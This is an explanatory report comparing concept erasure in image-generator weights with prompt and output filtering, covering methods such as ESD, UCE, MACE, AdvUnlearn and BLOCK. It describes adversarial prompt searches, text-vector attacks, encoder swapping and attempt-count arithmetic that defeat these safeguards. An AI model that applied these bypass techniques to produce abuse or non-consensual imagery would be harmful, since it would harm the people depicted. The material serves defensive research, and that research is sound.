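# Removing harmful concepts from image generators versus filtering their outputs

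## How image generators work and where a safeguard can act

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of images and captions, largely from the web, and what a model can draw depends on that data. A model that produces landscapes and product photographs may therefore also produce sexual images of children, nude pictures of people who did not consent, gore, or a convincing likeness of a private individual.

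Developers can try to stop an image generator from producing harmful content in several ways. Concept erasure means editing a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. In this literature, a concept is a category of visual content, such as nudity, a painter's style, or one person's face. Training data filtering means leaving images of the concept out before training starts. Input and output filters leave the model unchanged and use classifiers to check the prompt or the finished image. Researchers disagree about whether erasure really removes a concept from the model, how well filters hold up against determined users, and which of these measures still work once anyone can download the model.

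### From prompt to picture

Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, notes that most widely used open-weight image models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change, are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Early versions worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced this computation by running the diffusion model only on latents, small grids of numbers that represent compressed images. Their autoencoder has an encoder that shrinks an image to a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels.

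Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that much of the erasure research still relies on, follows this design. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a list of vectors. Version 1 uses a fixed, pretrained encoder named CLIP, according to *stable diffusion v1 1*, the model card from CompVis, the research group behind the original release. Next the sampler, the code that runs the generation, draws a latent of pure noise. A denoising network called a U-Net takes this latent, the current step number and the text vectors, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The sampler subtracts some of the predicted noise and calls the network again, typically for a few dozen rounds. The decoder then converts the clean latent into an image in a single pass.

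The network learns to do this from spoiled examples. During training, the developer's code takes the latent z₀ of a real image, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The coefficient ᾱₜ is close to 1 at early steps, where little noise is present, and close to 0 at late ones. The code then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's predicted noise and the true noise ε. No one gives the network a list of concepts. What it learns about nudity or a particular face is stored in weights that it also uses for other images, which is why erasure is difficult. Most erasure methods depend on an assumption stated in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), that concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the model, so an edit can change one without affecting the rest.

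Text reaches the picture through layers known as cross-attention. For each location in the latent the network computes a query vector, Q, and for each text vector a key, K, and a value, V. It then combines them:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that sum to one. A location whose query closely matches the key for "dog" takes in mostly the value for "dog". The prompt influences the U-Net only through the matrices that produce the keys and values, which is why a family of erasure methods edits those matrices and little else.

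### Classifier-free guidance

A network that merely takes the prompt into account tends to follow it loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the sampler asks for two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation that Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use, with small changes of letter:

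ε̃(zₜ, c) = ε(zₜ, ∅) + s · [ε(zₜ, c) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

Here c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans write this as (1 + w) · ε(zₜ, c) − w · ε(zₜ, ∅), where s = 1 + w. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the sampler uses only the prompted prediction, and above 1 it goes beyond that prediction, further from the unprompted one. For example, if the unprompted prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, a scale of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. Higher scales improve the quality of individual images but reduce variety.

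One network makes both predictions. Training randomly drops the caption from some examples, so the network also learns to denoise without one.

The bracket in the formula gives the direction in which a piece of text changes the prediction. If c is replaced with the name of an unwanted concept and the bracket's sign is reversed, the sampler moves away from that concept. In the example above, this gives 0.2 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.3. Inference-time steering applies this kind of correction while the image is forming and leaves the weights unchanged. Some erasure methods use the reversed direction as a training target, so that the edited network makes the correction itself.

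### Newer architectures

FLUX, the model family from the German company Black Forest Labs, differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in what it predicts and how it combines text and image. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes FLUX.1 as a rectified flow transformer. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · ε, where x is the clean latent, ε is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity along that line, ε − x, instead of the noise alone. A transformer replaces the U-Net and processes text and image tokens in one sequence, where every token can attend to every other. The text tokens are discarded at the end.

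FLUX therefore has no separate cross-attention layer through which the whole prompt must pass, so a method that edits such layers in Stable Diffusion needs redesigning for FLUX. FLUX.1-dev also uses two text encoders, CLIP and a larger language model, T5-XXL, according to *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026). An edit to CLIP alone would leave the prompt's path through T5-XXL unchanged. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a successor that couples the transformer with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model.

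Guidance works in both models that predict noise and models that predict velocity. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both types make one prediction with the prompt and one without, and so give the same kind of difference between the two. Developers sometimes compress the two calls into one. Batifol and colleagues produced the open-weight version of FLUX.1 Kontext by guidance distillation, which trains a network to give the guided result directly. Steering code that needs both predictions then has to make the extra call again.

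Researchers commonly use "diffusion model" for flow-matching systems as well; *ConceptAttention* (2025) does so explicitly for convenience. The term does not cover every new generator, however. In November 2026 NVIDIA released open weights for Nemotron-Labs-Image, which builds a picture token by token, much as a language model writes a sentence. A check on the finished image still works there, but an edit that targets noise prediction cannot be applied because the model does not predict noise.

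### Five places to intervene

The earliest point at which a safeguard can act is the training data. According to the model card *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs filtered its pre-training data for several categories of "not safe for work" material and for known child sexual abuse material. A developer who later finds a gap in such a filter can close it fully only by training the model again.

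Once a model exists, the developer can change its weights, in the text encoder, the attention layers or elsewhere in the denoising network. Concept erasure works this way. It overlaps with machine unlearning, a wider family of methods for undoing what a model learned from some of its data. Xie and colleagues distinguish strict unlearning, which tries to cancel the influence of particular training images, often for privacy, from erasure, which targets a concept regardless of which images taught it. Commercial developers do similar work. Black Forest Labs (2026) credits its post-training measures with reducing vulnerabilities in its models by 77 to 98 percent before release, and adds that ordinary moderation during deployment can remove most or all of the remainder for sexual abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images. Both claims are the developer's own assessments, and the second depends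 on someone running the moderation.

The remaining safeguards act on each request. An input filter checks the prompt, or a picture that the user uploads, before generation begins. Steering acts during sampling. An output filter is a classifier that checks the finished image before the user sees it. In the download of Stable Diffusion 1.4, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the safety checker is in its own folder, alongside those for the text encoder, the U-Net and the decoder, and the generator works without it.

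Who controls the points where a safeguard can act depends on how people reach the model. With a hosted model, users send requests to a service whose operator keeps the weights. For example, users reach OpenAI's Images 2.6, released on November 4, 2026, through ChatGPT, Codex and a programming interface, as the Chinese business outlet 财经网 reported in *OpenAI发布图像生成模型Images2.6* (2026). Security researchers call this kind of access, without the weights, black-box access. They call access to the weights themselves white-box access.

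| Where the safeguard acts | On a hosted service | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer selects it | The developer's selection stands, but anyone can train the model further on other images |
| Weights | The operator holds them and can replace them | Every holder of a copy can change that copy |
| Prompt | The operator checks it and can log it | The user decides whether to run a check |
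| Sampling | The operator runs the code and chooses which settings to offer | The user runs the code and controls every setting, including the starting noise |
| Finished image | The operator checks it before delivery | The user decides whether to run a check |

On its page for *flux 2 klein 4b*, a small FLUX model, NVIDIA asks users to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. A company that builds a product on the model may well do this, but someone who wants forbidden images has no reason to.

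Many models are available with both black-box and white-box access. Black Forest Labs sells access to FLUX 3 Image Klein through its own service and also releases the weights for free. Outside companies host the open-weight FLUX.2 [dev], and each becomes an operator that may run its own filters or none. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which business customers license the weights, fine-tune them and run the resulting model on their own machines. The customer then has white-box access, while its end users may have only black-box access.

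### How people adapt a released model

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of images to make it better at a particular kind of picture. It uses the same procedure as the original training and can change any weight in the network. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as when a retailer adapts a model to its catalog or an illustrator adapts one to a house style.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. For a weight matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, the add-on might be the product of a 1,000-by-8 and an 8-by-1,000 matrix, with 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. People share these add-ons as small files, separate from the model.

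Personalization teaches a model one specific subject, such as a person, a pet or a product, so that it can place the subject in new scenes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that three to ten pictures are enough, and that with efficient methods the training usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor.

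The necessary hardware is now common. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a model of 5.6 billion parameters that runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. It has a base version meant for fine-tuning and supported LoRA from the day of release. Users can also adapt some models without white-box access, because some operators sell fine-tuning as a service. These operators can screen the images that customers submit.

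Newer models can also do much of what personalization does, with no extra training. FLUX.1 Kontext takes a reference picture along with the prompt and carries the subject over into the new image; FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten such pictures. This weakens erasure as a protection for a real person's likeness. A developer can break the link between a celebrity's name and face in the weights, but a user can still supply the face by uploading a photograph. For a private individual, the model may never have learned a likeness to erase. A hosted service therefore has to protect likenesses by checking uploads.

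### Measuring whether a safeguard works

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden concept, as judged by a stated detector. They measure a filter by its true positive rate, the share of forbidden items it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of acceptable items it flags by mistake. Most classifiers output a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which to block. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

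A success rate can look reassuringly small and still mean little, because a failed attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. Creţu and colleagues therefore count attempts, in a measure they derive from a formal security game. If each independent try succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The attempts needed are the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

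where α is the chance of success that the attacker wants. Solving for n gives ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r), rounded up. With r at 5 percent and α at 95 percent, the attacker needs 59 tries. With r at 0.5 percent the figure is 598. For small r, dividing 3 by r comes close enough.

Suppose a model produces a forbidden image on half of all attempts and an output filter catches 90 percent of those images, independently each time. The chance that any one attempt gets a forbidden image past the filter, r, is then 5 percent. A filter that catches 99 percent lowers r to 0.5 percent, so the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, or 598 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. How much this helps depends on where the model runs. FLUX 3 Image Klein generates an image in about 4 seconds on a high-end consumer card, so 598 attempts take roughly 40 minutes on a machine that nobody else observes.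 On a hosted service, the operator logs each attempt and can suspend the account long before the 598th.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attackers learn which wordings get through. An average success rate of 5 percent over a set of test prompts could mean that one prompt in twenty works every time, and an attacker who has found such a prompt needs only one attempt.

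Detector errors also affect the measured success rate, which equals the true rate r times the detector's true positive rate, plus (1 − r) times its false positive rate. If r is 0.5 percent and the detector recognizes 90 percent of forbidden images but also flags 2 percent of harmless ones, the measured rate is 2.4 percent, almost five times the true rate, and the attempts needed appear to fall from 598 to 122. A detector that misses many forbidden images makes a safeguard look better than it is.

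Published studies evaluate images in quite different ways. For nudity, Tae and colleagues use NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, and report both a strict count, based on five explicit categories, and a permissive count. For violence, they use Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images. Other researchers use a vision-language model, which can take context into account but whose output may change with the wording of the prompt. Creţu and colleagues mostly used human raters, who judged whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in for material the researchers could not generate.

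## The case for changing the model's weights

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) objected to filters mainly because users can remove them, as anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.4 could do with its safety checker. Users can also remove inference-time steering. Training on cleaned data avoids this problem, but the training run for Stable Diffusion 2.0 took about 150,000 GPU-hours, far too much to repeat whenever someone discovers another unwanted concept. The researchers proposed editing the finished model instead, and argued that removing a concept from a model's parameters makes it "safe to distribute its weights".

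A safeguard in a model's weights is copied with the model and works without an operator. Users cannot switch it off by editing the program around the model, because the safeguard is not in that program. For example, a small company might build a drawing app on a downloaded model without considering moderation. If the model's developer erased the concept of nudity before release, the app's users would still get some protection.

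Other researchers who work on erasure accept that filters are useful on hosted services. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering and steering as effective when users can reach a model only through a programming interface, but easy to bypass for anyone who has the source code. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats output filtering as suitable only for services that don't release their models' weights.

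How much protection erasure gives is less settled, even within the 2023 paper. According to its abstract, a user with the weights cannot circumvent the erasure, but a later passage claims only that nobody can do so easily. The weaker claim is the better supported one, because an erasure can be bypassed with further training, a specially constructed input or a copy of the unerased original. Disabling a filter, by comparison, takes only a small change to the code. Most of the research below used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights were already public, so users could get the unerased model. The argument for erasure is much stronger when a developer erases the concept before the first release.

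### ESD: reversed guidance as a training target

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, follows from a statement about probabilities. Let P\*(x) be the probability that the original model produces image x, and P\*(c|x) the probability that x shows the concept c. The edited model should produce x with probability

P(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c|x)^η

Images that clearly show the concept become rarer, and the number η controls by how much. Bayes' rule gives P\*(c|x) = P\*(x|c) · P\*(c) / P\*(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and then taking the gradient with respect to the image eliminates P\*(c), which does not depend on the image. The result is

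∇log P(x) = ∇log P\*(x) − η · [∇log P\*(x|c) − ∇log P\*(x)]

A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scaling factor, an estimate of this kind of gradient. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction from the original model gives the training target:

ε_target = ε\*(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε\*(zₜ, c) − ε\*(zₜ, ∅)]

ESD thus trains the reversed guidance of steering code into the weights.

If the original model predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent with an empty prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "nudity", then the target is 0.20 − (0.50 − 0.20) = −0.10 at η = 1 and −0.70 at η = 3. Ordinary guidance then enlarges the effect. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's final prediction would be 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. If the edit at η = 1 leaves the empty-prompt prediction at 0.20, the edited model's final prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.30) = −2.05, so the same prompt pushes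 the picture in the opposite direction.

Training uses a frozen copy of the model and a trainable one. The trainable copy partly denoises an image for the prompt c. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without. Training moves the trainable copy's prediction toward the target computed from those two predictions. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps, using one image in each. They supplied only the name of the concept and no photographs, because the model generates its own training images. This is a considerable advantage when a developer could not lawfully collect images of the concept.

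The result depends on which weights the training changes. Cross-attention layers respond to the words of the prompt, while the remaining layers help to draw a thing whether or not the prompt names it. ESD-x edits the cross-attention layers and suits removing an artist's style, since it acts mainly when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u edits the rest of the U-Net and suits removing nudity, which can appear without anyone asking for it. Using ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style also removed parts of that style from pictures in the manner of other artists.

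"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tests nudity erasure on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, though many contain no explicit words. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts. ESD-u at η = 1 cut this by 83 percent, to 134. Raising η to 3 and then 10 increased the reduction to 88 and 92 percent, but it also harmed unrelated pictures. A classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects fell by 7 percent at η = 1, 14 percent at η = 3 and 34 percent at η = 10.

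Some concepts were only partly removed. After the researchers erased "church", the model left out the crosses but often still drew the building, and the classifier recognized a church in 54.2 percent of images, down from 73.8 percent.

### UCE: solving for the new weights

ESD trains the model separately for each concept. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which calculates the new weights directly in less than a minute. UCE edits only the cross-attention matrices that produce the keys and values.

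For each matrix, the developer draws up a list E of text vectors to erase and a list P of vectors to preserve. Every vector c in E receives a destination, c\*, and the old matrix's output for that destination becomes the target v\* = W_old c\*. For an artist's name the destination might be the word "art". For nudity it is the empty prompt. The new matrix W is the one that minimizes

Σ_{c in E} ‖Wc − v\*‖² + Σ_{c in P} ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

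The erase term, on the left, is small when erased concepts give the outputs of their destinations. The preserve term is small when listed concepts give the same outputs as before. Since the whole expression is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero yields the answer in one step:

W = (Σ_E v\*cᵀ + Σ_P W_old ccᵀ) · (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

A toy example shows why the preserve list matters. Suppose that text vectors have two entries and that W_old is the single row (1, 1). The concept to erase is (1, 0), with a target output of 0, and the concept to preserve is (0, 1), with a target output of 1. The solution is W = (0, 1), which produces both outputs exactly. But the output for a related concept that nobody listed, (0.6, 0.8), falls from 1.4 to 0.8. If the developer adds this concept to the preserve list, the solution becomes (0.18, 1.24). The related concept's output is then 1.1, closer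 to the original 1.4, but the erased concept's output rises from 0 to 0.18, and the first preserved concept's output rises from 1 to 1.24.

Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, which makes the same conflict easier to avoid, but it still appears once the lists are long enough. Erasing 100 artists at once left general image quality close to the original model's, but erasing 500 severely degraded it, even with the other 500 artists on the preserve list.

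UCE needs only text as input. It affected unrelated images less than ESD did, but it also removed less nudity. In the UCE paper's comparison on I2P, UCE reduced nudity detections by 49 percent and ESD-u by 64 percent. The figure for ESD-u in the original ESD paper was 83 percent, so such percentages are safe to compare only within one study. On object classes, UCE was better at both erasing the target and preserving other objects. A classifier recognized the erased object in 2.6 percent of images, against 12.6 percent for ESD-u, and other objects in 79.8 percent, against 63.2 percent.

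Researchers have kept extending the approach. Kim and Qi describe EMCID, which adds a training stage before the closed-form update and can make more than 1,000 edits at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the closed-form update several times, producing a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

### MACE: a hundred concepts at once

The text encoder also mixes information between tokens, so in a prompt about a puppy, several vectors besides the one for "puppy" carry information about the animal. When Lu and colleagues replaced the "puppy" vector with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. If an edit deals only with a concept's name, the model can therefore still draw the concept from the other vectors.

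The MACE method first closes off this route with a closed-form update much like UCE's, but applied to the neighboring words. The update changes those words' keys and values to what they would have been if the prompt had contained a more general term, such as "sky" in place of "airplane".

It then trains a separate LoRA for each concept. The original model draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks the region M where the concept appears. Training reduces

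Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention map for the tokens of the name and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. Locations inside the region learn to ignore the name. Lu and colleagues concentrated this training on the later, less noisy steps of generation. The early steps settle only a rough outline that could belong to any face, and the identity emerges afterward. Changing the early steps in order to erase Bill Clinton could thus spoil pictures of Bill Murray.

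A hundred LoRAs interfere with each other if a developer averages them. MACE instead solves another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that gives each LoRA's output on that LoRA's own concept and the original output on general text. To measure how much these precautions contribute, the researchers erased 100 celebrities and used a face-recognition program to check 100 others whom the model was supposed to keep. With plain averaging and no focus on later steps, the program recognized 32 percent of the kept celebrities. The least-squares merger raised this to 62 percent, and adding the focus on later steps raised it to 85 percent, compared with 94 percent for the original model. For the erased celebrities, recognition fell from 96.5 to 4.3 percent.

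This is strong evidence that erasure can target individual people with limited damage to others, at least when the user asks for them by name. But performance declined as the number of erased concepts rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could prevent the method from handling thousands. A policy covering every private individual would be infeasible, and the developer would also have to know all their names.

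On I2P, MACE reduced NudeNet's detections from 743 to 111. In the same test, ESD-u reduced them to 123 and UCE to 182. Feet accounted for 39 of MACE's 111 detections, so the total overstates how much serious nudity remained.

### SalUn: choosing the weights to retrain

ESD, UCE and MACE all fix in advance which layers to edit. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, let the data decide. They start with a "forgetting" set, D_f, of images that show the concept, and calculate how strongly the denoising error on those images, ℓ, depends on each weight. The mask

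m = 1 if |∇ℓ(θ; D_f)| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

selects the weights with the largest gradients. Setting the threshold γ to the median selects half of them, and the other half stay frozen.

Training then adjusts the selected weights to link the concept's prompt with an image of something else, so that "airplane", for example, leads to a picture without an airplane. A second term in the loss repeats ordinary training on a set of remaining images to preserve the model's other abilities. The choice of weights matters, because with a random mask of the same kind, the model sometimes produced noise and its pictures of other classes got worse.

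SalUn therefore needs two collections of images, while ESD needs only one word. This makes SalUn harder to use for images that are illegal to possess. But it erased objects very thoroughly. When Stable Diffusion was edited to erase a class of object, an average of 99.8 percent of the images it produced for that class no longer showed the object, according to a classifier. The average for ESD was 99.4 percent. Both averages cover ten classes.

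Fan and colleagues also compared SalUn with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, which most erasure studies don't do. When a small image classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training images, the SalUn version differed from the retrained one by an average of 1.15 percentage points across four measures. When it had to forget half, the gap was 2.65 points. They omitted the comparison for Stable Diffusion because retraining would cost too much. The near-perfect scores on objects therefore show what the edited generator draws, but not how closely it resembles a generator that never saw the images.

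### Training against inputs that revive the concept

An edit can hold for ordinary descriptions of a concept and fail for unusual ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested ESD with an automated search for slightly altered prompts and recovered nudity in 73 percent of cases. They then built such a search into the erasure itself. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between two problems:

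- Find the input c′, close to the erased concept, that best makes the current model reproduce what the original would have drawn.
- Adjust the weights to erase c′, using ESD's loss.

This is adversarial training, which researchers had earlier used to make image classifiers harder to fool. Applying it directly to the U-Net lowered the attack success rate to 43 percent but badly damaged ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on 243 harmless prompts. Each prompt named an everyday object, and a language model had screened out those related to nudity. Picture quality recovered, but the attack success rate rose again to 65 percent.

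Editing the text encoder instead of the U-Net resolved much of this conflict. The attack success rate fell to 21 percent, and picture quality was slightly better than in the protected U-Net version. The penalty was still necessary because plain ESD on the text encoder let only 3.5 percent of attacks succeed but ruined unrelated images.

An edited text encoder can also be moved to other models without more training. When Zhang and colleagues inserted theirs into Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack success rate fell from 96 to 16 percent. In Protogen and DreamShaper, two community models descended from Stable Diffusion, it fell from 83 to 43 percent and from 90 to 61 percent. But users can just as easily replace the edited encoder with the original CLIP encoder, which is public. In an open release, a safeguard located entirely in the text encoder is therefore not much harder to remove than a filter.

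AdvUnlearn also did less well against an attack that requires white-box access and feeds a new text vector straight into the model. That attack recovered nudity in 39 percent of cases. Srivatsan and colleagues attribute such failures to gaps in the search. They also argue that a model loses quality when it must keep adapting to a growing set of hostile inputs.

STEREO, their alternative, separates the search from the final edit. It repeatedly erases the concept and looks for a text vector that brings it back, saving each one. It then discards this heavily edited model, returns to the original and erases once, against all the saved vectors together. The final stage uses a sum of guidance directions:

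ε̃ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + Σⱼ ηⱼ · [ε(zₜ, pⱼ) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

Here ηⱼ is negative for the saved vectors and positive for an anchor, a harmless concept that helps keep the result natural. If the prediction is 0.20 for an empty prompt, 0.50 for a saved vector with weight −1, and 0.30 for an anchor with weight +1, the result is 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.00. ESD would give −0.10, so the anchor moves the prediction part of the way back toward an ordinary one. STEREO needs no outside images or prompt lists.

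Srivatsan and colleagues report that the method largely preserves the quality of harmless images. *SuMa* (2025) confirms that it resists the text-vector attack but finds that it reduces image quality. SuMa's own method maps the group of directions that represents a concept onto the group for a closely related concept, so a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. Li and colleagues, in *AEGIS*, address the same trade-off without any retained data. When an update that protects other images conflicts with the erasure, their method removes only the conflicting part of the update.

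### What the researchers measured on ordinary prompts

Most of these studies check for side effects by generating pictures from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. The CLIP score measures how well each picture matches its caption. The following results are for nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

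| Method | FID, original → edited | Change in CLIP score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 14.50 → 13.68 | −0.4% | Gandikota and colleagues |
| UCE | 14.49 → 14.84 | −0.2% | Gandikota and colleagues |
| MACE | 14.04 → 13.42 | −6.2% | Lu and colleagues |
| SalUn | 16.70 → 33.62 | −7.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.70 → 19.34 | −6.8% | Zhang and colleagues |

Two of the edited models have a better FID than the original. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models", the paper that introduced ESD, suggests this is because COCO contains no nudity, so when a model stops producing it, its pictures become more like the reference photographs. FID alone can therefore hide damage. MACE has the best FID of the models in its own paper's comparison on nudity, but its pictures match their captions noticeably less well than the original's. ESD-u and UCE do almost no damage by either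 measure, but ESD-u failed against 73 percent of altered prompts.

### Erasure in newer models

Several of these methods depend on the layout of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which FLUX does not share. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), older methods leave traces of the concept on FLUX because it lacks separate cross-attention layers. Edits tied to particular tokens are also fragile on FLUX, because the concept can survive when the mapping from prompt to tokens shifts. *GEM* (2026) left STEREO out of its comparison because the available version did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. ESD and UCE could be adapted, although there was little guidance on which FLUX weights to train for ESD.

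Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed *EraseAnything* specifically for these models. It trains a LoRA by alternating between two sets of goals, for which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the formulas. The lower level erases the concept by applying ESD's reversed guidance to the velocity that FLUX predicts and by suppressing attention at the positions of the concept's tokens. The upper level protects everything else through ordinary training on unrelated concepts and a term that compares the erased concept's attention features with those of other concepts. The method needs more data than ESD because it requires examples of what to keep.

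Among later variants, *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) masks individual neurons instead of fine-tuning the weights. FlowErase-RL treats erasure as reward maximization, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses distillation to erase several concepts together. FlowErase-OPD also describes DVE, which requires no training. DVE calculates the difference between the velocities for the unwanted concept and a safe substitute, and corrects the picture only when the user's request points in the unwanted direction. The correction is precise, but it is a form of inference-time steering and so lacks the portability that motivates erasure.

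Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, found a place to intervene that many recent generators share. Between the text encoder and the main network there is a small layer through which text information has to pass. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the old layer but splits its work into separate features:

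z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc),  ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the text vector and z is a much longer list of features. TopK keeps the 32 largest features and sets the rest to zero. The output ŷ should match the original layer's output. Because so few features are active at a time, each tends to stand for something specific.

To remove a concept, the developer finds the features its name activates and pairs each with a feature that the empty prompt activates. The developer then replaces the first feature's column in W_dec with a rescaled copy of the second's. If the concept's name activates its feature at 2.0 and the empty prompt activates the paired feature at 0.5, the scaling factor is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. The concept's feature now contributes 2.0 × 0.25 = 0.5 times the paired feature's column, the same as the paired feature contributes for an empty prompt, so the concept's name has the same effect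 as no text.

BLOCK trains its transcoder on text alone, using 17,600 prompts in the published tests. Preparing FLUX.1-dev took about 90 minutes, and each concept then took about a second to remove. Each image took 0.43 seconds longer to generate. Because the method doesn't use noise prediction, it also works on Infinity, a generator that builds pictures from tokens. In the experiments, it removed ten concepts one after another with only a gradual decline, while repeated edits with UCE accumulated errors. BLOCK was less effective on styles missing from the transcoder's training prompts.

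Kumar and colleagues compared three of these methods on FLUX.1-dev, using the I2P prompts for nudity:

| Model | Detections | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 605 | 21.32 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 |
| UCE, adapted | 173 | 30.71 |
| BLOCK | 153 | 22.78 |

UCE still suppresses nudity on FLUX but harms other images much more than it did on Stable Diffusion. EraseAnything harms them the least of the three methods. Even BLOCK leaves a quarter of the original nudity detections, compared with 15 percent for MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so erasure on newer models does not yet match the best results on the older one.

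The study's removal scores for artistic styles on FLUX are harder to interpret. BLOCK scores 88.6 percent, meaning that a vision-language model failed to recognize the erased style in that share of images. But the same vision-language model recognizes the requested style in only 31.8 percent of images from unedited FLUX, which would therefore score about 68 percent with nothing erased. UCE's score of 67.4 percent is no better than that. The object results are more reliable, because the vision-language model recognizes 95.3 percent of objects in images from unedited FLUX. BLOCK's removal score for objects is 93.2 percent.

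Kumar and colleagues argue that BLOCK persists under white-box access. Unlike an attached module, its transcoder replaces a layer that the generator needs, so deleting it breaks the model. Replacing the text encoder does not bring the concept back either, so BLOCK avoids the weakness of AdvUnlearn's encoder. But they assume that the user lacks the original layer, which is in the public download for FLUX.1-dev.

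## The case for filtering prompts and finished images

Developers who erase a concept from a model's weights have to anticipate the requests that might produce it. An output filter avoids this problem because it classifies only the finished image, whether the user named the forbidden thing, hinted at it or uploaded a photograph of it. This is the main argument for filtering, and it is strongest on hosted services.

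Operators also like filters because they can change them easily. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the wide use of filters to their flexibility and modularity. A filter runs separately from the generator, so an operator can measure its errors, move its threshold or replace it without retraining anything else. An operator can also apply different rules to different customers, for example by letting a medical publisher generate anatomical pictures that a children's app would block. A filter leaves the pictures it lets through unchanged, whereas every user of a model edited with MACE gets pictures that match their captions somewhat less well. However, a filter inconveniences people whose harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

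A blocked request also gives the operator evidence about the person who made it. The operator can log the attempt, suspend the account and report the user to the authorities. When an erased model responds to a forbidden prompt with a harmless image, the erasure itself doesn't alert anyone to the attempt.

Some harms can't be detected from the finished image alone. A nude picture of an invented adult can look just like one of a real person who never agreed to it. To tell them apart, the operator needs the prompt and any photograph the user uploaded, so hosted services usually check these as well as the finished image.

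### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

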